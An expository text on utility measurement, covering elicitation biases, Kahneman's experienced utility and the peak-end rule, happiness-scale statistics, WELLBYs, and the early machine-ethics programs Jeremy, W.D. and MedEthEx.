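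### How the questions change the answers

If people obey the axioms of expected utility, an analyst will get the same utilities from them however the questions about gambles are asked. Suppose Ruth says that £80 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of £200. If £200 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, £80 has a utility of 0.5. The sum she named, £80, is called a certainty equivalent. The analyst could instead name the £80 and ask her what chance of £200 would be just as good. Her answer, called a probability equivalent, should be 50%.

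In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested this by asking people one type of question and later building the other type from their answers. Their four experiments covered gains and losses and both orders of asking. Probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities. If Ruth says 60%, the utility of £80 is 0.6 by probability equivalence and 0.5 by certainty equivalence. That gap is twice the size needed to change her choice of job.

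Changing the probability in the question also changes the answers. *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), by Mark McCord and de Neufville, who had worked on the airport study, lists this among the faults of the usual methods. Another is that analysts use one answer to construct the next question, so an early error can grow. McCord and de Neufville recommended comparing gambles only with other gambles, never with a certain amount, because people put extra value on certainty. In *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2010), Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility works well for choices far from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects. Their result supports that recommendation, but it is a problem for the standard gamble in health, in which one of the two options is always certain.

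Analysts often set the weights in the additive formula by swing weighting, which is quicker than using gambles. Suppose Omar is also choosing a job, and his offers cover the same ranges of pay and holiday as Ruth's. He imagines a job with the lowest pay and the least holiday, and decides which of the two he would rather raise to its best level. He picks pay and gives that swing 100 points, then gives the swing in holiday 50. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of two thirds for pay and one third for holiday. If both utility curves are straight lines, £1,000 is worth two days of holiday to him.

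If his offers covered only £10,000 of pay instead of £20,000, the swing in pay would be worth half as much, and the two weights should be equal. Someone who kept the original weights because pay is more important than holiday would be treating £1,000 as worth four days. In 1993 Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber asked people to weight the same attributes over different ranges, and found that they adjusted their weights too little. Gregory Fischer reported in 1995 that the size of the error depends on the method. People took most account of the range when they traded one attribute directly against another, less when they used swing weights, and least when they rated importance.

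Fischer and Detlof von Winterfeldt had written one of the first reviews of these techniques, *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (1973). In 1988, von Winterfeldt studied a different fault with Weber and Franz Eisenführ. They asked people to weight three objectives, described with a total of three to six attributes. People gave an objective more weight when it was divided into more attributes, although the objective itself had not changed. An analyst who splits "environment" into noise, air and water but leaves "cost" whole will therefore tend to bias the result towards the cleaner option.

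### Finding preferences or making them

Some psychologists concluded from results like these that elicitation often creates the preferences it seems to measure. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found an example in 1971. One of their bets offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both have an expected value of about $3.95. The psychologists asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets like these, and later to set a selling price for each bet. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Neither the choice nor the price is obviously the mistake, so it is hard to say which bet these students really preferred.

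Decision analysts can accept most of this. In 1993 Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared a good analyst to an architect who helps people build a defensible set of values, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers existing ones. Keeney had likewise recommended the procedure to help a decision maker "get his preferences straight", and thought that a willingness to think hard about consequences mattered more than mathematical training. One of his best sessions was with a nurse with a liberal arts degree who ordered blood for a hospital.

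Analysts also check the results. In an early study that Keeney describes, Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land with different cloud heights, visibility and amounts of fuel. They built a utility function for each pilot, compared its implications with his direct choices between forty pairs of situations, and found the agreement satisfactory.

A check of this kind can expose a contradiction, but it can't show which answer to give up. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 50% for the best pay when the analyst asks one way, and 55% when he asks another. Either figure would make her answers consistent, but 50% leads her to the job with more holiday and 55% to the one with more pay. She values the offers nearly equally, so she could reasonably decide on something she left out, such as which manager she liked. When one option stays ahead under every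 plausible way of asking, as may happen with very unequal options, it matters much less whether the analyst found her preferences or helped to make them.

All of this depends on one person being willing to revise their answers. Ruth has a reason to reconsider when two of her answers conflict, because she has to choose one job. But if the Director of Airports would displace a thousand people to save a certain sum, and those people would not, neither side has contradicted itself. Both sets of answers could still be consistent after further questions.

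## Experienced utility and the return to measuring feelings, from the 1990s

Decision analysts infer utility from people's choices, and a small change in the question can change what they infer. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent two decades studying inconsistent choices, turned to measuring feelings. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is a number, inferred from a person's choices, that represents their preferences. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is from moment to moment.

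They illustrated the difference with a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One toaster gives him an electric shock, but he forgets it by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. Anyone who studied only his choices would assign the toasters the same utility.

### From moments to a total

The raw material is instant utility, or moment utility, which is how good or bad a person feels right now. Remembered utility is the person's own judgement of an episode afterwards. Total utility is what the episode was really worth, and Kahneman and colleagues proposed three conditions that it should meet:

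1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, to an episode does not change its total.
2. Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Given some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

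where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and gives a neutral moment the value 0. If differences between ratings also have meaning, v is unnecessary, and the total is simply the area under the curve that Edgeworth's hedonimeter would have drawn.

The function v matters because pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as pain rated 4. Comparing durations can show how much worse it is. If Ruth judges one minute at 8 to be exactly as bad as three minutes at 4, pain at 8 is three times as bad as pain at 4. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so it can supply the unit of intensity that Bentham lacked. But this works only if Ruth judges whole episodes correctly, and the experiments below give reasons to doubt that she can.

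The method also needs a real zero. Without one, nobody could say whether lengthening an episode by a mildly unpleasant minute makes it better or worse. Kahneman and his co-authors compared pleasure and pain to heat and cold, which also meet at a distinctive neutral point. Which water temperature feels neutral depends on what the hand is used to, but they held that the neutral feeling itself stays constant. They thought it could even support comparisons between people. If so, it would give Ruth and Omar a common zero, but adding up their gains and losses also requires a common unit.

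Kahneman and his co-authors apply the third condition to feelings, not activities. It can still hold if a morning of tennis changes whether Ruth would enjoy an afternoon walk more than a book. If tennis has tired her, the walk will feel less pleasant, and she will rate it lower.

Under these conditions, neither the order of the moments nor their date affects the total, so Bentham's propinquity drops out of the sum. The conditions also limit how much a short pleasure can justify. If ten minutes of pleasure lead to an hour of discomfort, the total is positive only if the pleasure is, on average, more than six times as intense as the discomfort. The authors suspected that addicts who don't regret their addiction remember both feelings but ignore how long each lasted.

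### More pain with a better ending

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people's memories of pain add up in this way. They asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. All of them used a dial to report their pain throughout both trials, on a scale from 0 to 14.

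After both trials, the experimenter told each student that there would be a third and asked which of the first two he would rather repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. Among the 21 students whose pain had dropped by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

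Kahneman explained such results by the peak–end rule, under which people judge an episode by the average of its worst (or best) moment and its last. Suppose the pain is 8 for 60 seconds in both trials and, in the long one, then falls steadily to 5 over another 30 seconds. Pain averages 6.5 during those extra 30 seconds, so they add 195 to the integral.

| Trial | Integral of pain over time | Peak | End | Peak–end average |
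|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 × 60 = 480 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | 480 + 6.5 × 30 = 675 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The long trial is worse by the integral but better by the peak–end average. The integral's exact totals depend on treating the ratings as proportional to pain, but its ranking holds for any v that counts the extra seconds as painful, because the long trial contains everything in the short one plus more pain.

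Most students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. This is correct if "overall" means "on average", since the average is 7.5 in the long trial and 8 in the short one, but it doesn't explain why a student would volunteer for the extra half-minute. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use the information. One muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense". In other experiments, people who compared written descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side almost always chose the one with less pain.

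Psychologists call this duration neglect. It also appeared when people watched pleasant or disgusting films in versions of about 45 seconds and two minutes. The peak–end average of their ratings predicted their later judgements well, and including the film's length barely improved the prediction. All these episodes were short and the subjects were passive, so the results may not apply to a marriage or a career.

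### The colonoscopy studies

In 1996 Donald Redelmeier, a Toronto physician, and Kahneman published a more realistic test, a study of 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) and 133 having kidney stones broken up. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute. Their examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but length had almost no correlation with the total pain they later reported (0.03). Reported total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak–end average, the mean of the pain at its worst and at the end.

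An observer rated the pain of another 53 patients, who gave no ratings during the procedure, and the observer's peak–end average predicted the patients' later judgements about as well. Kahneman and colleagues took this as evidence that people share a common scale. The result shows that patients don't use the numbers at random, but a stoic patient may both wince less and report less for the same pain, so the observer's rating and the patient's report would both be too low.

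Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, reported a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before. These patients rated the pain of their final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9.

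The researchers hoped that a better memory of the procedure would make patients more willing to come back. Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings. The trial supported duration neglect more than the peak–end rule. Average pain predicted patients' ratings better (a correlation of 0.56) than either the peak (0.44) or the end (0.33) alone, while duration hardly predicted them at all (0.10).

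If the extra minutes do bring some patients back for screening, a utilitarian can defend them easily, because catching a cancer early prevents far more suffering than the extra minutes cause. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that doctors who know about the effect do not face a serious ethical dilemma. A patient who will never need the procedure again is a harder case. Judged by the integral, the doctor should remove the instrument at once, although the patient will then remember the examination as worse. But a bad memory can itself be painful, and a full integral would include every later moment of that pain.

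### Sampling a life

People cannot record their feelings on a dial all day, so experience sampling prompts them at random moments to report how they feel and what they are doing. Psychologists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s with electronic pagers and now run it on phones. If the moments are truly random, the average report estimates the average height of the curve, and multiplying it by the number of waking hours estimates the area under it. People bias the estimate if they ignore prompts when they are driving or enjoying themselves too much to stop.

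Kahneman, Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method, in 2004. People divide the previous day into episodes. For each one, they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, who they were with, and how strongly they felt each emotion on a list. Suppose Omar gives eight hours of work a net score of 2, an hour of commuting −1, two hours with friends 5 and three hours of television 3. Multiplying each score by its hours gives a total of 16 − 1 + 10 + 9 = 34. Because the durations come from the start and end times, duration neglect can't distort the sum. The ratings still rely on memory, which Sidgwick distrusted, but only memory of the previous day.

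In the first large study, 909 working women in Texas gave their highest ratings to sex and socialising and their lowest to commuting and working. They rated looking after their children below watching television. Many parents would object that this can't be the right measure of what their children are worth to them, but the integral takes account of that objection only if it is reflected in how they feel.

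### Income and happiness

Such measurements can help settle the dispute over whether money buys happiness. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton (2010) analyzed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives higher on a ladder from 0 to 10, and this held across the whole income range. The survey also asked whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. By this measure, emotional well-being stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000 a year.

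Matthew Killingsworth (2021) found no such plateau in 1.7 million reports from his experience sampling app. About 33,000 employed Americans rated how they felt at the moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their average feeling rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they reported that happiness in Killingsworth's data did level off above an income of about $100,000, but only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. Among happier people it kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. The Gallup survey had missed this because most people gave the happiest possible answers, so it could identify unhappy people but not measure how happy the rest were. All three agreed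 that the effect was small, with median happiness only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

Whether emotional well-being keeps rising at the highest incomes remains unresolved. Mikkel Bennedsen, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2024), argued that it plateaus at around $200,000, a level that few respondents reach. The same year, Killingsworth reported that people with millions of dollars were more satisfied with their lives than people on high salaries, but life satisfaction is a different measure from feelings in the moment.

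The collaborators settled the disagreement by tracing it to the survey questions and the way the answers were averaged. They did not show that higher income makes people happier, since being cheerful may help people earn more. The finding that happiness still rises with income depends only on the order of points on the scale. The finding that it rises faster at the top compares the sizes of differences, so it is meaningful only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of feeling.

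### Relabelling the scale

Suppose that two people on Ruth's street rate their happiness at 5 and 5, and two on Omar's street rate theirs at 3 and 6. Ruth's street has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If the scale is only ordinal, we can relabel the 6 as a 9, because that keeps all four people in the same order. Omar's street then has the higher average, 6 to 5. This assumes that the step from 5 to 6 is larger than it looks, and nothing in the answers rules that out.

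No relabelling could have reversed ratings of 5 and 7 against 4 and 6, because the first street is ahead at both the bottom and the top. But many surveys offer only three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and people who give the same answer may differ a great deal. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, worked out what it would take to be certain that group A is happier on average than group B:

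- nobody in A gives the lowest answer
- nobody in B gives the highest answer
- the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one

The last condition is necessary because everyone in A who gives the middle answer might be less happy than everyone in B who gives it. Real surveys almost never meet these conditions.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Bond and Lang showed that this rarely helps. Replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order, but the group's mean becomes

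e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a wider spread now raises the average. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. With c at 1, A's new mean is 3.08 and B's is 3.67. The groups change places once c passes 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²), which is 0.53 here. If the happier group has the wider spread, the relabelling −e^(−ch) does the same job by stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Only exactly equal spreads prevent a reversal, and no statistical test can show that two spreads are exactly equal.

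In an appendix to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children, disability and unemployment, and could reverse all of them. One was the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. On the usual assumptions, both the average and the spread of happiness in surveys from 1973 to 2006 fell as income rose, the average only slightly. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the shrinking number of very unhappy people, and at c = 0.68 the relationship turns positive. Bond and Lang used the skewness of American incomes as a comparison. A relabelled scale is equally skewed when c × σ is 1.29. With σ at roughly 0.6 in these surveys, a c of 0.68 gives only about 0.4, so the reversal needs no extreme assumption. The positive relationship becomes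 statistically significant at the 5% level only from a c of about 2.25, which would make happiness roughly as skewed as incomes, though with the long tail at the bottom instead of the top.

The choice of labels resembles Sen's example in which one policy had the higher total welfare and another had the higher total of the square roots of welfare. Someone who widens the gaps at the bottom of the scale may believe that miserable people are further from contentment than their answers suggest, or may think that gains to miserable people matter more. Survey answers alone can't show which reason applies.

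All of this still assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Where a survey had four or more possible answers, Bond and Lang could test that assumption, given a normal or lognormal distribution, and they rejected it every time.

### How people use scales

*The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, places Bond and Lang's scepticism in a long line of doubts about such data. Defenders of the data accept the mathematics but deny that people use scales as strangely as a reversal requires. The philosopher Michael Plant has argued that respondents want to be understood, so they choose the interpretation they expect others to choose, and that the obvious interpretation is that the steps on the scale are equal. The economist Andrew Oswald tested this with height, which he could check. In 2008 he reported that when people marked on a line how tall they felt,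 their marks rose roughly in proportion to their real height.

Happiness cannot be measured directly, so in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared people's ratings of their feelings with what they did next. They used surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia that had followed people for years. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information. To show that the steps on the scale are equal, however, the chance of leaving must also rise in proportion to dissatisfaction, and it may not, since people may put up with a mediocre job for years and then suddenly leave.

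Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that the steps between points are unequal, but only mildly. They then repeated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 published papers, allowing for unequal steps. The direction and statistical significance of effects on reported well-being seldom changed, but their relative sizes often did.

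Suppose losing a job lowers people's average well-being rating from 5 to 4, and living by a noisy road lowers it from 8 to 7.5. By these ratings, losing the job is twice as bad. If each step in the lower half of the scale represents a fifth more well-being than a step in the upper half, it is 2.4 times as bad. Both still lower well-being, but for a council choosing which problem to spend money on, saving ten jobs would now do as much good as reducing noise for 24 people, rather than 20.

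Kaiser and Lepinteur have a stronger argument than Bond and Lang about the direction of effects, provided their experiments represent how people answer real surveys. If marriage raises people's happiness on the survey scale, it probably does make them happier. But a utilitarian calculation also has to compare the sizes of different effects, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found the data unreliable for that.

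### A price for a year of satisfaction

Governments have begun to use numerical measures of well-being. A well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. In 2021 the UK Treasury recommended valuing it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value the government already placed on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and the higher one from estimates of how much income it takes to raise life satisfaction.

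Suppose a scheme that finds companions for lonely people raises the life satisfaction of 500 of them by 0.4 points each for two years. That makes 500 × 0.4 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million at £13,000 each. If the scheme costs £3 million, its benefits exceed its cost even at the lowest price per WELLBY.

The calculation counts a point the same for everybody. When economists added up what people would pay, Omar's peace and quiet was worth less than Ruth's because he couldn't afford to pay for it. But the equal weight is a convention, like the one for QALYs, and it relies on a step from 3 to 4 being as large as a step from 8 to 9.

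Comparing a better life with a longer one also requires knowing the score at which people would find life no better than being dead, which need not be the 0 at which the printed scale begins. Suppose a treatment gives one patient ten more years at a satisfaction of 7, and a housing programme raises the satisfaction of 60 people by one point for a year. If that score is 0, the treatment produces 70 WELLBYs, more than the programme's 60. If it is 2, the treatment produces 50, fewer than the programme.

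The WELLBY also differs from the integral that Kahneman and his co-authors proposed. Life satisfaction is a judgement about a life, closer to remembered than to instant utility, so it may leave out most of how the year felt. Officials use it because one question is cheap to ask and produces one number. Bond, who prefers several measures, called the single summary score "a really seductive thing" in an interview written up for Purdue University (Paul 2019).

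### More than a sum of moments

Kahneman and colleagues proposed total utility for cases in which somebody has already decided that experience is the right standard, such as choosing between two painful treatments. They never claimed that pleasure and pain are all that matters. *Back to Kahneman* argues that even these cases may be hard to find, because the ratings must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the episode must be independent of others that a person might combine it with. A colonoscopy may come close to meeting these conditions, apart from the dread beforehand and the relief at a clear result, but a honeymoon doesn't, because memories of it will affect the couple's later experiences for decades.

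A deeper objection rejects the third condition for the integral, that a part contributes the same amount wherever it falls. The philosopher J. David Velleman (1991) compared a life that begins in misery and gets steadily better with one that begins happily and gets steadily worse. Even if the moments in the two lives add up to the same total, most people think the first life goes better. A defender of the integral cannot explain this preference by the pride the first person takes in having come so far, because the equal totals already include that feeling. Anyone who still prefers the first life values its direction as well as its moments.

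A hedonist can attribute this preference to the peak–end rule working on a larger scale. In 2001 Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to judge the life of a fictional woman who died suddenly. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less so. This reverses the cold-water result, since extra pleasure made the whole seem worse. Yet it is hard to believe that the woman would have been better off without those five years.

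But the two cases differ somewhat. The students in the cold-water experiment had no reason to want the extra half-minute. People who see the two trials described side by side choose the short one, whereas people who compare Velleman's two lives in the same way still prefer the one that improves. If a preference survives that comparison, calling it a bias assumes that only moments count, which is what the hedonist set out to show. Kahneman himself moved some way towards his critics. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that he had given up defining well-being by experience alone, because a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want for their lives and must take account of both the experiencing self and the remembering self.

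## Jeremy, a program for hedonistic act utilitarianism, 2004–2007

Economists and psychologists had worked mainly on where the numbers in a utilitarian sum should come from. In 2004 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote a program to do the arithmetic, using rough estimates from its user. They named it Jeremy, after Bentham. According to Machine Ethics, the website of their research programme, it dates from a workshop that year.

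In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wrote that they wanted to find out whether increasingly autonomous machines could follow ethical principles, and to make ethical theory more precise by programming it. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory clearly intended to make ethics computable. They defined the right act as the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, so it depends on what the user can foresee, not on what actually happens.

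### How the program works

The user describes an act and names a person it affects. They then choose one of five answers for how the act would make that person feel, and one of three for how likely the feeling is. They do this for each person and each act under consideration. Jeremy converts the answers into numbers:

| Amount | Code | Likelihood | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
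| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The rest of the algorithm is short:

1. For each act, multiply each person's amount by its likelihood.
2. Add up the products to get the act's net pleasure.
3. Display the act with the highest net pleasure. If several acts tie, display them all as equally correct.

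In symbols, V(a) = Σᵢ mᵢ(a) × qᵢ(a), where mᵢ(a) is the code for how act a would make person i feel and qᵢ(a) is the code for how likely that is.

Suppose Ruth wins a raffle and can give away one of two prizes. She could give Lena a day at a spa, which Lena would very likely find very pleasurable, or give Omar and his sister three days in a caravan, which each of them is somewhat likely to find somewhat pleasurable. Ruth doesn't mind which she gives. The spa scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the caravan scores 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0, so Jeremy recommends the spa.

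The result depends on "very pleasurable" counting twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable", and Anderson and colleagues gave no argument for that ratio. If "very pleasurable" were coded as 1.2 instead of 2, the five answers would stay in the same order, but the spa would score 0.96 and the caravan would win, as it would with any code below 1.25. A decision analyst would have tested the ratio by asking Lena whether a pleasant day for certain is as good as an even chance of a very pleasant one, but Jeremy uses the same codes for everybody.

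The length of the two treats also matters, but the 2006 article describes no input for it. In 2007 the Andersons published a fuller formula, in which each person's net pleasure is intensity × duration (in days, for example) × probability. One day at the spa still scores 1.6, but three days in the caravan now score 3.0, so the two published versions of the algorithm recommend different prizes on the same facts.

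### Where the program departs from the theory

Jeremy accepts one feeling and one likelihood per person, and assumes that the person otherwise feels nothing. That doesn't fit Ruth's trip to the beach, which she would love if it stayed dry and dislike if it rained. If she enters "very pleasurable" and "very likely" for herself, the sum leaves out her displeasure if it rains.

The lowest code for displeasure is also −2, so toothache and torture, both "very displeasurable", count the same. Suppose a prank would very likely put one person in agony and mildly amuse three onlookers. Jeremy scores it −1.6 + 3 × 0.8 = +0.8, which is better than doing nothing. Hedonistic act utilitarianism doesn't imply this, because agony may be hundreds of times as bad as mild amusement is good. Jeremy also overstates small risks. A one-in-a-million chance is "not very likely", and coding it as 0.2 makes it 200,000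 times too large.

The 2006 version has inputs for three of Bentham's seven circumstances: intensity, certainty and, through the list of names, extent. The 2007 formula adds duration. Neither includes propinquity, but a hedonist who values a pleasure equally whenever it comes does not need it. Fecundity and purity have no inputs of their own, so the user has to include later feelings in a single answer. For example, Jeremy's user has to weigh Ruth's dinner against her possible hangover before answering, whereas Bentham's procedure gave them separate entries. Jeremy is clearer than Bentham about alternatives because it compares several acts and lets the user enter doing nothing as one of them.

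### What a machine adds

Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than a person could. It would calculate strictly where people only estimate, would be impartial, and could consider every possible act. They concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as human beings, "given the same data that human beings would need".

The claim about arithmetic is true but modest, since Ruth's choice of prize took only three multiplications and an addition. The Andersons pointed out in 2007, using a president's decisions as an example, that a machine would help more with a decision that affects a million people. But someone would then have to supply a million estimates for each option.

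Impartiality is harder to secure, because the program weights everyone equally only after the user has estimated how each person will feel. Suppose Ruth uses Jeremy to decide whether to hold her Sunday dinner. She enters it as somewhat pleasurable for herself and Lena and somewhat displeasurable for Omar next door, all very likely. The dinner scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8, against 0 for cancelling. Omar accepts the other entries but changes his own to "very displeasurable". The dinner now scores 0, and Jeremy displays holding it and cancelling it as equally correct. The program treats the three of them impartially both times, but it has no way to detect whether Ruth is understating Omar's displeasure or he is exaggerating it.

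Considering more acts seems the most promising of the three advantages. Jeremy compares only the acts its user types in, but the Andersons imagined a better adviser that would prompt people to think of alternatives and of everyone affected. Even the existing input screen might do some of this prompting, because someone who has to name each person an act affects may remember a neighbour they would otherwise have forgotten.

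The Andersons accepted that getting the information would remain a challenge for artificial intelligence, but they thought it could be separated from computing the right act once the information was available. Gips had made a similar division in *Towards the Ethical Robot*. He considered it extremely difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of an action, and he identified the system's ethical component with the function that evaluates the resulting situations.

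That division is reasonable for the prediction problem, because a forecast of rain is not a moral judgement and a utilitarian can take it from whoever forecasts best. But Jeremy's user supplies most of the evaluation as well as the predictions. Ruth has to decide how bad Omar's night would be, which is the measurement problem, and whether it would be as bad as Lena's day would be good, which is the commensuration problem. The program contributes only the scale of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which the programmers chose without measuring anything. A defence of consequentialism for machines, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, cites the program and later claims that a machine can compute utility more reliably than human moral arithmetic ever could, but for Jeremy this is true only of the multiplication.

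### A demonstration

Jeremy belonged to the very young field of machine ethics, the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject in autumn 2005. The proceedings, listed by AAAI (2005), include a paper on Jeremy and a successor called W.D., a proposal to use statistics as a safety valve for machine behaviour, and a design for a utilitarian household robot, the Utilibot.

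Most of the contributions were philosophical. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) counted only three presentations that dealt with implementation and called them "pretty primitive". He also described two programs by Bruce McLaren that were more cautious than Jeremy, in that they don't recommend what to do. Truth-Teller compares two cases and points out their differences, and SIROCCO searches a database for cases similar to a new one.

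Anderson and colleagues reported no trial of Jeremy with users. Anderson and Anderson (2011) later wrote in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that Jeremy had established that a program can compute the correct act from a well-known ethical theory. It did, in the sense that the formula runs and returns an answer. The researchers could have run a simple trial by asking two people to describe the same situation independently and checking whether Jeremy gave them the same advice. Testing whether people who follow its advice produce more happiness would be much harder, and would require one of the measures of feeling that psychologists still disputed.

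### Why they gave up the theory

Anderson and colleagues judged ethical theories by four criteria. A theory should be consistent, never making the same act both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should be complete, covering any dilemma a person might face. It should be practical enough to follow, and its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Jeremy's developers thought hedonistic act utilitarianism was consistent and complete and could be made practical. The last judgement is generous, because Jeremy is easy to use because it accepts rough answers, and the act that scores highest on those answers may not be the one the theory favours. Sidgwick and Moore had doubted that people could do much better.

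What counted against the theory, for Anderson and colleagues, was the fourth criterion. Most ethicists, they wrote, believe that it allows violations of individual rights whenever these produce the greatest net good. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. (Importance matters to a hedonist only through its effects on people's pleasure, and the objection is just as strong if all six are equally important.)

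The Andersons also thought the theory conflicts with justice, because what people deserve depends on the past and the theory considers only future consequences. Suppose Ruth had promised the spa day to Lena, who has since forgotten about it, and another friend would enjoy it just as much. Ruth would give Jeremy the same answers for both friends, so the program would display a tie. Many people would say she should keep her promise. A utilitarian can reply that breaking promises weakens a useful habit, but Ruth would then have to estimate that effect and enter it.

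In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons observed that no action-based theory with a single principle is generally accepted. They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 had proposed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. A person should try to satisfy a prima facie duty, but a stronger duty can override it. Ross had no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and left that to intuition. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

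### Duties in place of a sum

W.D., named after Ross, still used addition, scoring each act on each duty and summing the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues then decided that weights could not express how duties are related, so their next program, MedEthEx, learned a rule from examples instead.

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each response gets three scores between −2 and +2, for preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. There are 18 cases, because harm and benefit each have three possible levels and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not.

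The program learned from four of the cases. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and the correct response is to accept his decision. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer, and the health worker should try again to change his mind.

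| Case | Response | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Antibiotic | Accept (correct) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again (correct) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |

These two cases are enough to rule out a weighted sum. Let h, g and a be positive weights for preventing harm, doing good and autonomy. Trying again scores higher in the chemotherapy case only if h + g is greater than a. Accepting scores higher in the antibiotic case only if 3a is greater than 4(h + g), which means a must be more than a third larger than h + g, so no positive weights meet both conditions.

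The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that fit all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It produced the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large improvement in the patient's life. This principle also resolves the other 14 cases.

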